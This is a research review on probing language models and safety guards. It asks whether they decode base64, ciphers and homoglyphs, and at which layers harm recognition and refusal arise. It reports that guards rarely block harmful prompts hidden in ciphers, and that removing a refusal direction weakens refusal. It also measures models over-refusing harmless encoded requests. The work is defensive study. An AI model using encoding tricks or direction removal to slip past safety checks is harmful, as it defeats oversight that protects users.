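Neuronpedia lists a feature at layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B that was automatically labeled "base64 encoding". The feature makes the model more likely to write "Sixty", "encoder" and "encoded", so it may activate on discussion of encodings rather than on encoded text.

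To show decoding, a feature would have to respond to a plain sentence about goats and to the same sentence in base64, but not to base64 about trains. No published example seems to exist. *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, comes closest. It describes features that respond to the same concept in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and in SVG (code for drawing images). A model can evidently connect a concept across very different text formats. However, the concept in those formats comes from the arrangement of shapes, whereas base64 hides the letters themselves.

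### The measurements that are missing

No published study seems to give a decoding depth for base64 in a model that has passed a decoding test. No study seems to have made even the basic layer-by-layer comparison of many base64 sentences with both their own plaintexts and other plaintexts. No one seems to have measured the delay relative to plain English, compared the three alignments, or separated common words from rare ones.

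A first study would be fairly easy because Ng's code and sentences are public, and a commenter in the online discussion reported that Qwen3.5-27B could hold the base64 exchange without tools. Researchers could encode the eight English sentences with zero, one or two spaces in front, which would add 24 inputs and cover all three base64 alignments. They could then check at each layer whether an encoded sentence is closer to its own plaintext than to the other seven plaintexts. Eight topics are too few to locate the depth precisely, but they would be enough to show whether the early convergence in Maunder's experiment was related to meaning.

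## Telling decoded content from length, format and memorised prompts

A study that compares hundreds of base64 sentences with their plaintexts can still mistake another property, such as length, for meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues checked their results on two content guards and 19 encodings for such false signals. In an ordinary significance test, one guard appeared to represent the content of 17 encodings and the other 12. After further controls, three encodings remained for each guard, and none was a cipher.

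### How the test works

The guards were Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, open classifiers with 8 and 7 billion parameters that label prompts safe or unsafe. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Without this matching, a probe could succeed just by telling topics apart. Each encoded prompt was a sentence naming the encoding, followed by the payload.

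For every one of a guard's 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues recorded the incoming vector at the payload's final token and again at the prompt's final token. At each of these 64 combinations of layer and position, they fitted a transferred probe on the harmful and harmless plaintexts and scored it on the encoded versions. The score for an encoding was the best of the 64 results:

T = max over ℓ and i of AUROC(ℓ, i)

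Picking the best result inflates the score. With 100 prompts of each kind, a useless probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 64 independent useless probes would typically reach about 0.6. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the encoded prompts 200 times, each time recomputing all 64 AUROCs and keeping the highest. An encoding passed if fewer than 5% of these shuffled maxima reached its highest AUROC with the real labels.

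The researchers took each guard's verdict from the same forward pass, counting a prompt as blocked if the guard scored "unsafe" above "safe". They could then look for prompts that a guard represented as harmful but did not block.

The table gives the number of encodings that still passed as they added each control.

| Control added | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling of labels | 17 | 12 |
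| Shuffling only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum score based on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on prompts not used to fit the probe | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison with plaintext in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

Some of the passes in the first row must be false, unless the guards can decode text that their base models can't. One guard has 17 passes, but its base model could decode only seven of the encodings, so at least 10 of those passes were false. The other has 12 passes, but its base model could decode only five, so at least seven were false.

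### Length

The harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the companion paper, reports that a rule ranking longer prompts as more harmful has an AUROC of 0.654. Encoding preserves this difference in length. Base64, for example, turns 86 characters of English into 116 and 74 into 100.

Ordinary label shuffling doesn't rule out a probe that only detects length, because it breaks the link between length and harm. The shuffled scores fall towards 0.5 while the probe's real score doesn't change, so the result looks significant. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the prompts into ten groups by length and shuffled labels only within each group. Long prompts were still more likely to be labelled "harmful", so a probe had to do better than length alone to pass.

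This control removed 11 encodings for Llama Guard and five for WildGuard. The researchers repeated it with 5 and 20 groups, because wide groups leave some differences in length and narrow ones leave few labels to swap. The control covers only length, but a Caesar cipher also preserves spaces, punctuation and the number of letters in each word, any of which might differ between the two sets.

### A floor above 0.5, and the Caesar cipher that failed it

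A significant result shows that a probe detects some difference between the harmful and harmless sets, but not that the difference is decoded content. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with a similar problem by giving probes a second task that they could learn only by memorising, with labels assigned at random. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

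selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 92% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points. Barez and colleagues explain that a low value means the probe may have used spurious features.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to transferred probes. Their control was the set of encodings that a guard's base model could not decode at all. Any score on these should come from something other than decoding. They set the floor at

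floor = mean control AUROC + 2 × standard deviation

If five control encodings had AUROCs of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, the floor would be about 0.70, and a cipher with an AUROC of 0.69 would fail. The actual floors in the final analysis were 0.707 for Llama Guard and 0.661 for WildGuard.

The floor ruled out the most striking result, in which Llama Guard seemed to decode a cipher without blocking the harmful prompts written in it. On one Caesar cipher, the probe suggested that the guard represented the harmful content of 77 out of 100 prompts, and the guard blocked none of them. But the guard's base model could not decode that cipher at all, and the score was only a few thousandths above those for other undecodable encodings. The length control had not exposed the problem. None of its 200 shuffles reached the real score, which is the strongest pass the test allows. WildGuard had three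 similar cases, with apparent rates of 76, 69 and 66 out of 100.

False positives do the most damage where a guard blocks least, because roughly

represented but not blocked = share with a positive reading × (1 − block rate)

Suppose a probe wrongly detects harm in 60 out of 100 prompts. If the guard blocks 90% of prompts, about six will be wrongly counted as harm represented but not blocked. If it blocks none, all 60 will be. Probe errors are therefore most likely to produce a dramatic but false result on a genuine cipher that the guard never blocks.

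The undecodable encodings define the floor, so it was bound to remove all of them, and their absence from the later rows isn't independent evidence that the method works. The results also depend on the choice of two standard deviations. On Llama Guard, they would have been stable for any multiplier from 2.11 to 3.44, but the chosen value of 2 lies just below that range.

Separate work on chat models supports measuring the AUROC floor instead of assuming it is 0.5. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) applied probes trained on plaintext to five character-level ciphers. When Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read the ciphers, the AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model on the ciphers, the same probes reached up to 0.9885, close to their 0.999 on plaintext.

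This is also a useful positive control, since it shows that a plaintext probe can detect harmful content in a genuine cipher once a model has learned to read it. It can't show at which layer the model decodes the text, because each probe combined activations from all the layers. The fine-tuning may have changed how the model processes the ciphers, so a model that learned them in pretraining could behave differently.

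### Prompts that the probe had already seen

In the original design, each encoded prompt was made from a plaintext prompt used to fit the probe. Suppose one of those plaintext prompts was "My neighbour keeps three goats", labelled "harmless". Each vector contains thousands of numbers and there were only 200 examples, so the probe could memorise each sentence's label. If the encoded sentence produced a vector similar to the plaintext's, the probe would then label it correctly even if the vector contained nothing about harm.

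To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on half of the plaintexts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC, which came from Llama Guard on homoglyphs (letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets), fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The original score of 0.985 already looked suspicious, because disguising the letters should not make harm easier to detect. A probe fitted on some plaintexts and tested on others scored only 0.935 at the same layer and position.

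Fitting on half the data could have lowered the score by itself, so Zhang and colleagues tested the same probes on encoded versions of prompts used to fit them. On seven combinations of guard and surface disguise, familiarity with the prompts raised the AUROC by 0.147 to 0.238. On the undecodable encodings, it changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and 0.048. A probe can recognise a sentence only if its encoded vector still resembles the plaintext one, which is unlikely when the model can't decode it. The floor comes from encodings on which familiarity makes almost no difference, so it could not have revealed the problem.

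This control removed one encoding, the wide letter forms used in East Asian text, from Llama Guard's list because it scored 0.706, just below the floor of 0.707. That margin means little by itself, but the encoding's scores on individual splits ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, and its average was below that of the Caesar cipher that the base model couldn't decode.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports the same mistake in four chat models. A probe for harm initially separated encoded prompts almost perfectly, but its AUROC on unseen prompts was only 0.618 to 0.811, and the authors withdrew the result.

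For a study of decoding depth, recognising an individual sentence can be valid evidence. If a vector for cipher text matches its own plaintext better than hundreds of other plaintexts of the same length, the model has probably recovered some of the content. But this match can't show that the model represents the content as harmful, which is the claim that matters for safety.

Leaks between fitting and test data can also distort the choice of layer. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes data in which each example had a near-copy with the opposite label. A probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244 when a random split put one copy in the fitting data and the other in the test data, and 0.56 when both copies stayed on the same side. A researcher looking for the first informative layer could therefore have reached a different answer depending on the split.

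### The wrapper around the payload

An encoded prompt differs from its plaintext in its altered characters and in an added sentence announcing the encoding. A guard might react to that sentence without decoding the payload. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding the same sentence to unencoded text. They kept an encoding only if the guard blocked harmful prompts in that encoding more often than harmless plaintext with the same sentence.

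WildGuard failed the comparison on text with accents and other marks added to the letters. It blocked 25 of the 100 harmful encoded prompts, but 44 of the 100 harmless plaintexts in the wrapper. Before this control, the probe had suggested that the guard represented the harm in another 56 encoded prompts without blocking them. Given the higher block rate on harmless text, those 56 prompts don't show that the guard failed to act on harm it had represented.

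The announcement had little effect on these guards. Even without the wrapper, WildGuard blocked 45 of the harmless plaintexts, compared with 23 for Llama Guard. Because the guards differed before any encoding, a researcher who tested only encoded prompts could easily mistake the difference for an effect of encoding.

Format can also cause a probe to misclassify prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. The two sets had similar lengths, but most test questions had a rigid format. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice or structured problems, the probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of them as tests. The rate was about the same at the other four layers reported, from layer 8 to layer 31, so comparing layers would not have revealed the error. Training on both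 formats in both classes reduced the error to 7.2%.

Researchers could fit a probe for decoded content in the same way, on plaintexts with and without the wrapper. The probe would then be less likely to pick up the announcement as part of the content.

### What remained

For both guards, only three encodings passed every control: homoglyphs, invisible zero-width characters between letters, and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treated reversed word order as a control, not a finding, because it leaves each word intact.

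The clearest remaining result was for zero-width characters, where the probe's AUROC was 0.767 on Llama Guard and 0.772 on WildGuard. Both guards therefore carried some information about harm despite the disguise. They blocked 83 and 71 of the 100 harmful prompts, respectively. Judging by the probe, they represented the harm in another 8.1 and 6.8 prompts on average but did not block them. These averages were 17 and 23 when the probe's training data included the prompts.

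Zhang and colleagues treat the new figures as lower bounds, because a probe without item memory misses more cases. They also emphasise that the ranges across the random splits, 2 to 16 for Llama Guard and 2 to 14 for WildGuard, exclude zero. But zero is too low a baseline, because the probe counted a prompt as represented if it scored above the 75th percentile of harmless prompts in the same encoding, and about 25% of harmless prompts would also pass that threshold. At that false-positive rate, the probe would count about 4 of the 17 and about 7 of the 29 harmful prompts that the guards let through.

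Llama Guard's 8.1 is about twice what false positives would produce, while WildGuard's 6.8 is no higher than false positives would produce. The AUROCs are reasonable evidence that both guards represent harm in zero-width text generally, but the evidence that they represent it in the prompts they fail to block is weaker, especially for WildGuard.

A positive probe reading doesn't show that the guard's verdict uses the content. Deleting the probe's direction would not settle this either, because *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing a single direction does not remove everything the probe detected.

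### Why the ciphers are unmeasured

None of the true ciphers or character codes, including base64, ROT-13 and Morse code, passed. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any of these encodings. Zhang and colleagues recorded these prompts as unmeasured rather than as unreadable to the guards.

Each prompt is given one of three values: represented, not represented or unmeasured. If an encoding passes the controls, a prompt's score determines whether it is marked represented or not represented. If the encoding fails, all its prompts are marked unmeasured, because there is no reason to trust either a high score or a low one. An earlier version of the software stored such prompts as "not decoded", which, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* explains, made a failure of the probe indistinguishable from a failure of the guard.

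A guard could represent the content of a cipher and still fail the test. The information might be spread over many tokens, take a form that a linear probe can't separate, or appear at a position other than the two tested.

For base64, though, a failure to decode is the most likely explanation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including both guards' base models, couldn't read it. The probes that He, Sel and colleagues tested worked on ciphers a model had learned, which makes a general failure of linear probes less likely. These results don't measure the guards themselves, and they aren't evidence about larger models that can read base64.

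### No layer is reported

Zhang and colleagues searched every layer at two positions but did not publish which layer or position gave the best score for any encoding. Their results therefore can't be used to test the late-formation hypothesis, even for zero-width characters, where the best score might come from layer 8 or layer 30.

Researchers could also estimate the decoding depth from the same recordings, since the best layer would only mark where the score peaks. The distribution of shuffled maxima accounts for the search over all 64 combinations, so its 95th percentile could serve as a threshold for every layer. Researchers could then look for the first layer where the score on unseen prompts exceeded both this threshold and a floor calculated for that layer, and compare it with the plaintext result.

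Researchers would still need to check whether a probe succeeds at a layer too early for the model to have understood the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fitted harm probes on plaintext at the first, middle and last layers of three models. Even at the first layer, accuracy was 94% to 98% on prompts from the same datasets, but it fell to between 23% and 33% on a new set of harmful prompts. The models can't have understood much by the first layer, so the high scores probably came from wording.

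In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, such as bread, but kept the sentence structure. The probes still classified at least 63% of these requests as harmful. Matched pairs like those in JailbreakBench make it harder for probes to rely on sentence structure, but may not prevent it. A transferred probe could therefore succeed in an early layer because the model has recovered a familiar phrase such as "How to make", even if it hasn't yet decoded the rest of the request.

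### Harmless prompts in the same encoding

Refusals need a similar control. If a model refuses 99% of harmful encoded prompts, it may recognise the harm, or it may refuse everything in that format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* separates these cases by sending harmless prompts through the same encoding and calculating

harm gap = refusal rate for harmful prompts − refusal rate for harmless prompts

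The table gives refusals per 100 prompts for four chat models, in plaintext and with homoglyphs.

| Model | Plaintext, harmful | Plaintext, harmless | Gap | Homoglyph, harmful | Homoglyph, harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

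On this encoding, Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful, while Qwen's still did. Yet Llama would score as slightly safer than Qwen on a benchmark with only harmful prompts. The difference in refusals doesn't seem to come from decoding harmless prompts less well. On homoglyphs, the models decoded harmless and harmful prompts about equally often, except for Tülu, which decoded 78% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the harmful ones.

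Much of Llama's change came from the wrapper. When the wrapper announced an encoding but the text inside was ordinary, Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Qwen refused only 12, about the same as without the wrapper. A high refusal rate on encoded text is therefore poor evidence that Llama decoded the content in time to recognise harm.

How refusals are counted can create the same illusion. The researchers instructed the language model that judged the replies to count any reply that only repeated the request as a refusal. When they gave it 1,500 pieces of bare ciphertext as replies, it classified every one as a refusal. On two encodings that none of the models could read, the measured refusal rate was close to 100% for both harmful and harmless prompts. A study of encoded text should therefore count replies that only repeat the request separately from refusals.

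The guards showed little sign of blocking text just because it was encoded. Among the encodings that passed every control, at most 1 in 100 harmful prompts was blocked without a positive probe reading. That figure is based on a lenient threshold and probes trained on the same prompts. With a stricter threshold and prompts not used in training, the rate rose to between 7 and 26 in 100, so this conclusion is less secure than the others.

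### Checklist for a claimed decoding depth

1. **Ability.** The model can decode the same payloads in nearly the same prompt, without first writing out the plaintext.
2. **Baseline.** The study gives the depth for plaintext, using the same method, position and threshold.
3. **Floor.** The score at the claimed layer is higher than the scores for encodings that the model can't decode, not just higher than 0.5.
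4. **Length.** The groups have similar lengths in both characters and tokens. An encoding can change how many tokens a sentence takes without changing its number of characters.
5. **Unseen sentences.** No sentence in the test appears in the fitting data in any form, including plaintext.
6. **Same-format controls.** The comparison includes sentences with different content in the same encoding and wrapper.
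7. **Several wordings.** The depth is similar when the prompt changes. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probe directions for one concept from 36 pairs of prompt wordings. Directions from the same pair had a cosine of 0.9995 across different sets of examples, but those from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.
8. **All layers.** The study publishes the score at every layer and position, states whether it reports the first or the best layer, and allows for the number of places searched.
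9. **Input handling.** The prompt reaches the model in the right form. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a duplicated marker at the start of the text left a probe on Mistral 7B at chance, and removing it changed which layer the researchers selected.
10. **Missing readings.** The study reports a layer or encoding that fails the controls as unmeasured. If early layers are unmeasured and layer 24 is the first to pass, the model decoded the text by layer 24, possibly much earlier.

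## Finding the layers that recognise harm and decide to refuse

The layer at which a model decodes text is evidence for or against the late-formation hypothesis only if researchers can compare it with the layer at which the same model recognises harm and decides to refuse. Studies of 32-layer models have placed safety-related activity anywhere from layer 3 to layer 31, mainly because they measure different things. Some test whether harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations at a layer. Others look for the weights that safety training changed, or alter a layer and check whether the model still refuses.

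### Harm is separable within the first few layers

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained simple classifiers to separate malicious from normal prompts using the vector at the prompt's last token. It tested five model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance on the input vectors, approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. Near-chance accuracy at the input is expected with a chat template, because the last token is then the same for every prompt and its vector contains no information about the request until attention adds some.

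Models with no safety training did about as well as chat models. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the same in 12 models, including pretrained-only versions and versions whose refusal behaviour developers had removed. A signal that is also present in models that don't refuse cannot, by itself, show which layers decide to refuse.

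The early signal may also partly reflect wording. Zhou and colleagues took their malicious prompts from three public datasets, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could have learned to recognise those two models' style. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes probably relied on wording too, since they failed on new harmful prompts.

Sparse-autoencoder features give some idea of what the early layers contain. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, looked at the features that harmful queries activated at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

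- Layer 3 had features for individual words and local meanings, such as lying and spying.
- Layer 7 had features for concrete scenarios, such as hoaxes and dangerous activities.
- Layer 11 had features for intent and deception, such as fraud and hiding evidence.
- Layer 15 had features for broad policy violations, such as abuse and illegal activities.

This order fits the idea that the first layers detect harmful words and later layers combine them into a harmful request. But the labels overlap, with "crimes" at layer 7 and "illegal activities" at layer 15, so some of the progression may come from how people or models described the features.

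There may be no single layer where recognition begins. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad fitted a harm direction at each layer and found that harmful prompts moved steadily further along it with depth, while harmless ones stayed flat or fluctuated. If the signal grows at every layer, the layer where recognition begins depends on the threshold chosen. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports high probe scores for many subcategories of harm across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, rather than in one band.

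### Signs of refusal in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the same position. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the first layers gave meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24, the tokens became broadly negative for malicious prompts and positive for normal ones, and the final layers turned them into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The pretrained version of the model showed no such pattern, although classifiers could separate its malicious and normal prompts equally well. Safety training therefore seems to connect an existing distinction to a negative response.

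To compare models, they measured how uniform these middle-layer guesses were. At each layer, they found the five tokens that appeared most often among the lens's top five guesses and averaged the share of prompts on which each appeared:

consistency(ℓ) = (1/5) × Σ share of prompts with token t among the top five guesses

Averaged over eight middle layers, the consistency score for malicious prompts was 0.81 in Llama-2-13b-chat and 0.25 in Vicuna-7b, which complied with far more of them. Across seven models, the consistency score had a correlation of −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) and −0.52 with compliance on plain malicious prompts. These correlations come from a small sample of models that differ in many ways besides safety training.

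The logit lens tends to give late readings, so the model may make its decision before layers 16 to 24. An intervention at layer 23 doesn't show where the decision happens. The researchers replaced the last token's vector at that layer with the vector from a harmless request about editing photos, and the later lens readings became affirmative. That vector largely determines the first word of the reply, so replacing all of it near the top of the network would have a similar effect wherever the model had made its decision.

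### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added a much smaller piece of information. They built a direction for each layer and each template token after the user's instruction, as for a concept probe, by subtracting the average vector for 128 harmless prompts from the average for 128 harmful ones. They then selected one of these vectors for each of 13 chat models. Adding it at the layer it came from made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, but they removed it at every layer, so only the addition test provides evidence about location.

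The selected vector came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 14 of 28 in Gemma 7B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Across all 13 models, the relative depth ranged from 0.26 to 0.78, with a median of 0.56. Within the Llama-2 family, it was 0.44 for the 7B model, 0.65 for the 13B model and 0.26 for the 70B model. The depth in one model is therefore a poor estimate of the depth in another, even when they share a developer and had similar training.

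These layers were the best under a particular selection rule, but they aren't necessarily the last ones that work. The rule chose the vector whose removal reduced refusal most, among vectors that could also induce refusal and that changed harmless replies little. It excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply represent the first word of a refusal. Adding a vector at layer 12 worked, so refusal could still be changed there, but this doesn't show whether adding one at layer 20 or 28 would also have worked.

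The strength of the effect varied too. The researchers scored it as

refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal. After the addition, harmless prompts averaged 7.68 in Llama-3 8B, equivalent to a probability of more than 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B they averaged 0.13, or about 53%, so the location is much less certain in that model.

Researchers can compute a difference of averages at any layer, so extracting a refusal direction at one layer doesn't show that the model recognises harm or decides to refuse there. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, extracts its directions at relative depths of 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75, which were set in advance by a formula.

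Later work has also questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal occupies multidimensional cones, each containing many directions that affect it. If so, one vector can be enough to cause refusal without being the only one that can, and a layer where that vector no longer works might still respond to another.

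### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the difference in internal activations between the two kinds of prompt reflects both harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing these usual cases with harmful prompts that a model had accepted and harmless prompts that it had refused. They made the comparison at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template.

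At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the models accepted clustered with other harmful prompts, but by the end of the template they clustered with accepted prompts. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused clustered first with other harmless prompts and then with refused ones. The end of the instruction therefore seems to represent mainly whether a prompt is harmful, and the end of the template mainly whether the model will refuse. The models also refused much less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggests that part of the decision forms at those tokens.

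Alternatively, the model may simply have changed its judgement of harm between the two positions. To test this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt such as a request for a cake recipe, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though either direction could make the model refuse an ordinary request.

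The harm and refusal directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between them was about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. *HARC* (2026) also treats them as separate and proposes training that couples them.

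A "harm direction" measured at the last token of the instruction may partly separate prompts by punctuation if harmless prompts in the dataset usually end with a full stop and harmful ones don't. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of that token explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 runs. Some signal seems to remain after subtracting the average for each final token, since readings from identically trained models still had a corrected correlation of 0.74 in the training recipes examined. A study of harm at this position should use harmful and harmless prompts with matching endings.

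The separation matters for depth because information about harm has to travel from the instruction to the template tokens, which takes at least one more attention layer. A refusal signal no longer needs that step. Suppose that adding a harm direction changes the reply up to layer 14, and adding a refusal direction changes it up to layer 26. The safety depth is 14, because content first recognisable as harmful at layer 20 can no longer lead to refusal by the usual route. A researcher who used only the refusal direction would overestimate the safety depth by 12 layers.

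### Weights that carry refusal

Comparing a safety-trained model with an otherwise matching model without that training shows where the training had its effects. Zong and colleagues copied weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful prompts the hybrid refused. They used two pairs of models, one with 28 layers based on Qwen and one with 32 based on Llama 3.1, and kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

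Most of the transferable refusal was in the feedforward networks. The Qwen hybrid refused 61 of 100 prompts when it received all the feedforward weights and 8 when it received all the attention weights. The researchers then copied feedforward weights in blocks of four layers. A greedy search, which adds the most useful remaining block at each step, chose layers 8 to 11 first on all three datasets for both pairs.

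The six-out-of-six result is weak evidence because the refusal counts behind it are low and sometimes tied. On one dataset, layers 8 to 11 of the Qwen pair produced 3 refusals out of 30, the same as four other blocks. For the Llama pair, they produced 2, 0 and 1 out of 30, and where they produced 0, they ranked first only on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. The larger test of the Qwen pair is better evidence. In that test, these layers produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23, and only 1 refusal on 100 harmless prompts.

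The two pairs also gave different results for the rest of the network. When the researchers copied all the weights in half of the layers, the Llama hybrid refused 18 of 30 prompts on one dataset with the lower half and none with the upper half. The Qwen hybrid refused 24 of 100 prompts with the lower half and 44 with the upper half. Layers 8 to 11 may be the most useful single block, but in the Qwen pair much of the refusal behaviour depends on higher layers.

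The blocks' effects also don't simply add up. The Qwen hybrid refused 64 of the 100 prompts with six of the seven blocks, more than with all seven. Zong and colleagues note that their method finds where safety information is stored, but not how the model computes with it. A weight at layer 10 may respond to harm that an earlier layer recognised, or help produce something that a later layer uses.

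### Scaling layers up and down

Li, Song and colleagues changed the layers of an already safe model instead. They multiplied the outputs of one layer's attention and feedforward parts by slightly more than 1, then by slightly less, and counted safe replies to harmful queries each time:

sensitivity(ℓ) = |safe replies with layer ℓ scaled up − safe replies with layer ℓ scaled down|

If scaling a layer up gives 1,500 safe replies and scaling it down gives 1,200, its sensitivity is 300. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 stood out in many of the 18 languages tested. The second and third most sensitive layers were also fairly sensitive, which suggests that safety depends most on layer 8 but not on that layer alone.

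The result agrees with the block that Zong and colleagues found. It also agrees with the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, which Arditi and colleagues read from the vector entering layer 12, just after layers 8 to 11 have run. This is the most convincing agreement about location because the methods are quite different, although the models are related rather than identical.

Scaling is still an imprecise test because it changes everything a layer does, including its contribution to understanding the request. The formula can also miss a layer that affects safety, since it gives a sensitivity of zero when scaling the layer up and scaling it down reduce safety equally.

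### Whether the regions are stable

An earlier method, which Li, Yao and colleagues published in 2025, looks for a band of consecutive "safety layers" in the early-to-middle part of a model. It first measures the angle between the last-token vectors of pairs of prompts:

gap(ℓ) = average angle between harmless and harmful prompts − average angle between pairs of harmless prompts

The gap stays near zero in the first few layers, widens over a middle range and then levels off. The range where it widens is a first estimate. To find the exact edges, the method scales the weights in a candidate band, extends the band one layer at a time and counts refusals on 731 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The band should end where the change in refusals is largest.

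Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both steps on four models. The first step replicated well, as ten sets of harmful prompts gave nearly the same pattern, with the gap widening in about the same place. In the second step, they could not reproduce the original refusal counts, and two other question sets gave different peaks. The peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 7B, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3 8B. The evaluation code was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 to judge refusals. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.88), so faulty counting is unlikely to explain the differences.

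The method's separation of harmful from harmless prompts replicates, but the precise band of layers it ties to refusal depends on the dataset. In the same kind of model, the gap also appears at later layers than those where classifiers first succeed. This is expected, because a classifier can use a difference too small to change the angle between whole vectors.

Li, Su and colleagues also tested three methods that look for individual weights or neurons. With each method, they identified one safety region per dataset for ten datasets, then divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. A value of 1 would mean the regions were identical. Most values were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. When they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary questions, no value was above 0.37.

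When this measure covers ten regions at once, it can give a low score even if they share most of their weights. If each region had 100 weights, with 90 common to all ten and 10 found in no other, the score would be 90/190, or 0.47. A moderate score is therefore compatible with a large stable core, but the scores after removing ordinary components are low enough to cast doubt on a core devoted to safety. In any case, these three methods cannot locate safety at a particular depth, because they pick the highest-scoring components within each weight matrix and so find some in every layer.

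### Evidence across languages

Other languages provide a useful test because they express the same request in a different form. Li, Song and colleagues found that layer sensitivities were only partly the same across languages. Besides the common peak at layer 8, Japanese and Korean had peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. They found similarly mixed patterns in three other models.

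Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found much later layers in three models and eight languages. They translated a set of questions about ethically doubtful uses of technology, recorded each model's reply and looked for sparse-autoencoder features at the last prompt token that predicted whether the reply was harmful. They ranked the features by mutual information,

I(s; y) = Σ p(s, y) log [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))]

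where s is the strength of the feature and y is the label of the reply. The table gives the layers with the strongest signal for three of the languages. "Harmful" features predict a harmful reply, and "safe" features predict a safe one or a refusal.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), harmful / safe | Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers), harmful / safe | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), harmful / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
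| English | 19 / 23 | 21 / 25 | 40 / 38 |
| German | 28 / 18 | 23 / 24 | 39 / 38 |
| Arabic | 27 / 30 | 24 / 21 | 34 / 35 |

In the early layers, mutual information was close to zero in every language. This does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose classifiers succeeded in those layers, because the two studies predicted different labels. Nearly all the questions that Upadhyaya and Sikdar used were potentially harmful, so a feature that detected a dangerous topic would be active on almost every prompt, whether the model answered or refused, and would have almost no mutual information with the reply. They also measured at the end of the template, which, if Zhao, Huang and colleagues are right, carries more information about the decision to refuse than about harmfulness.

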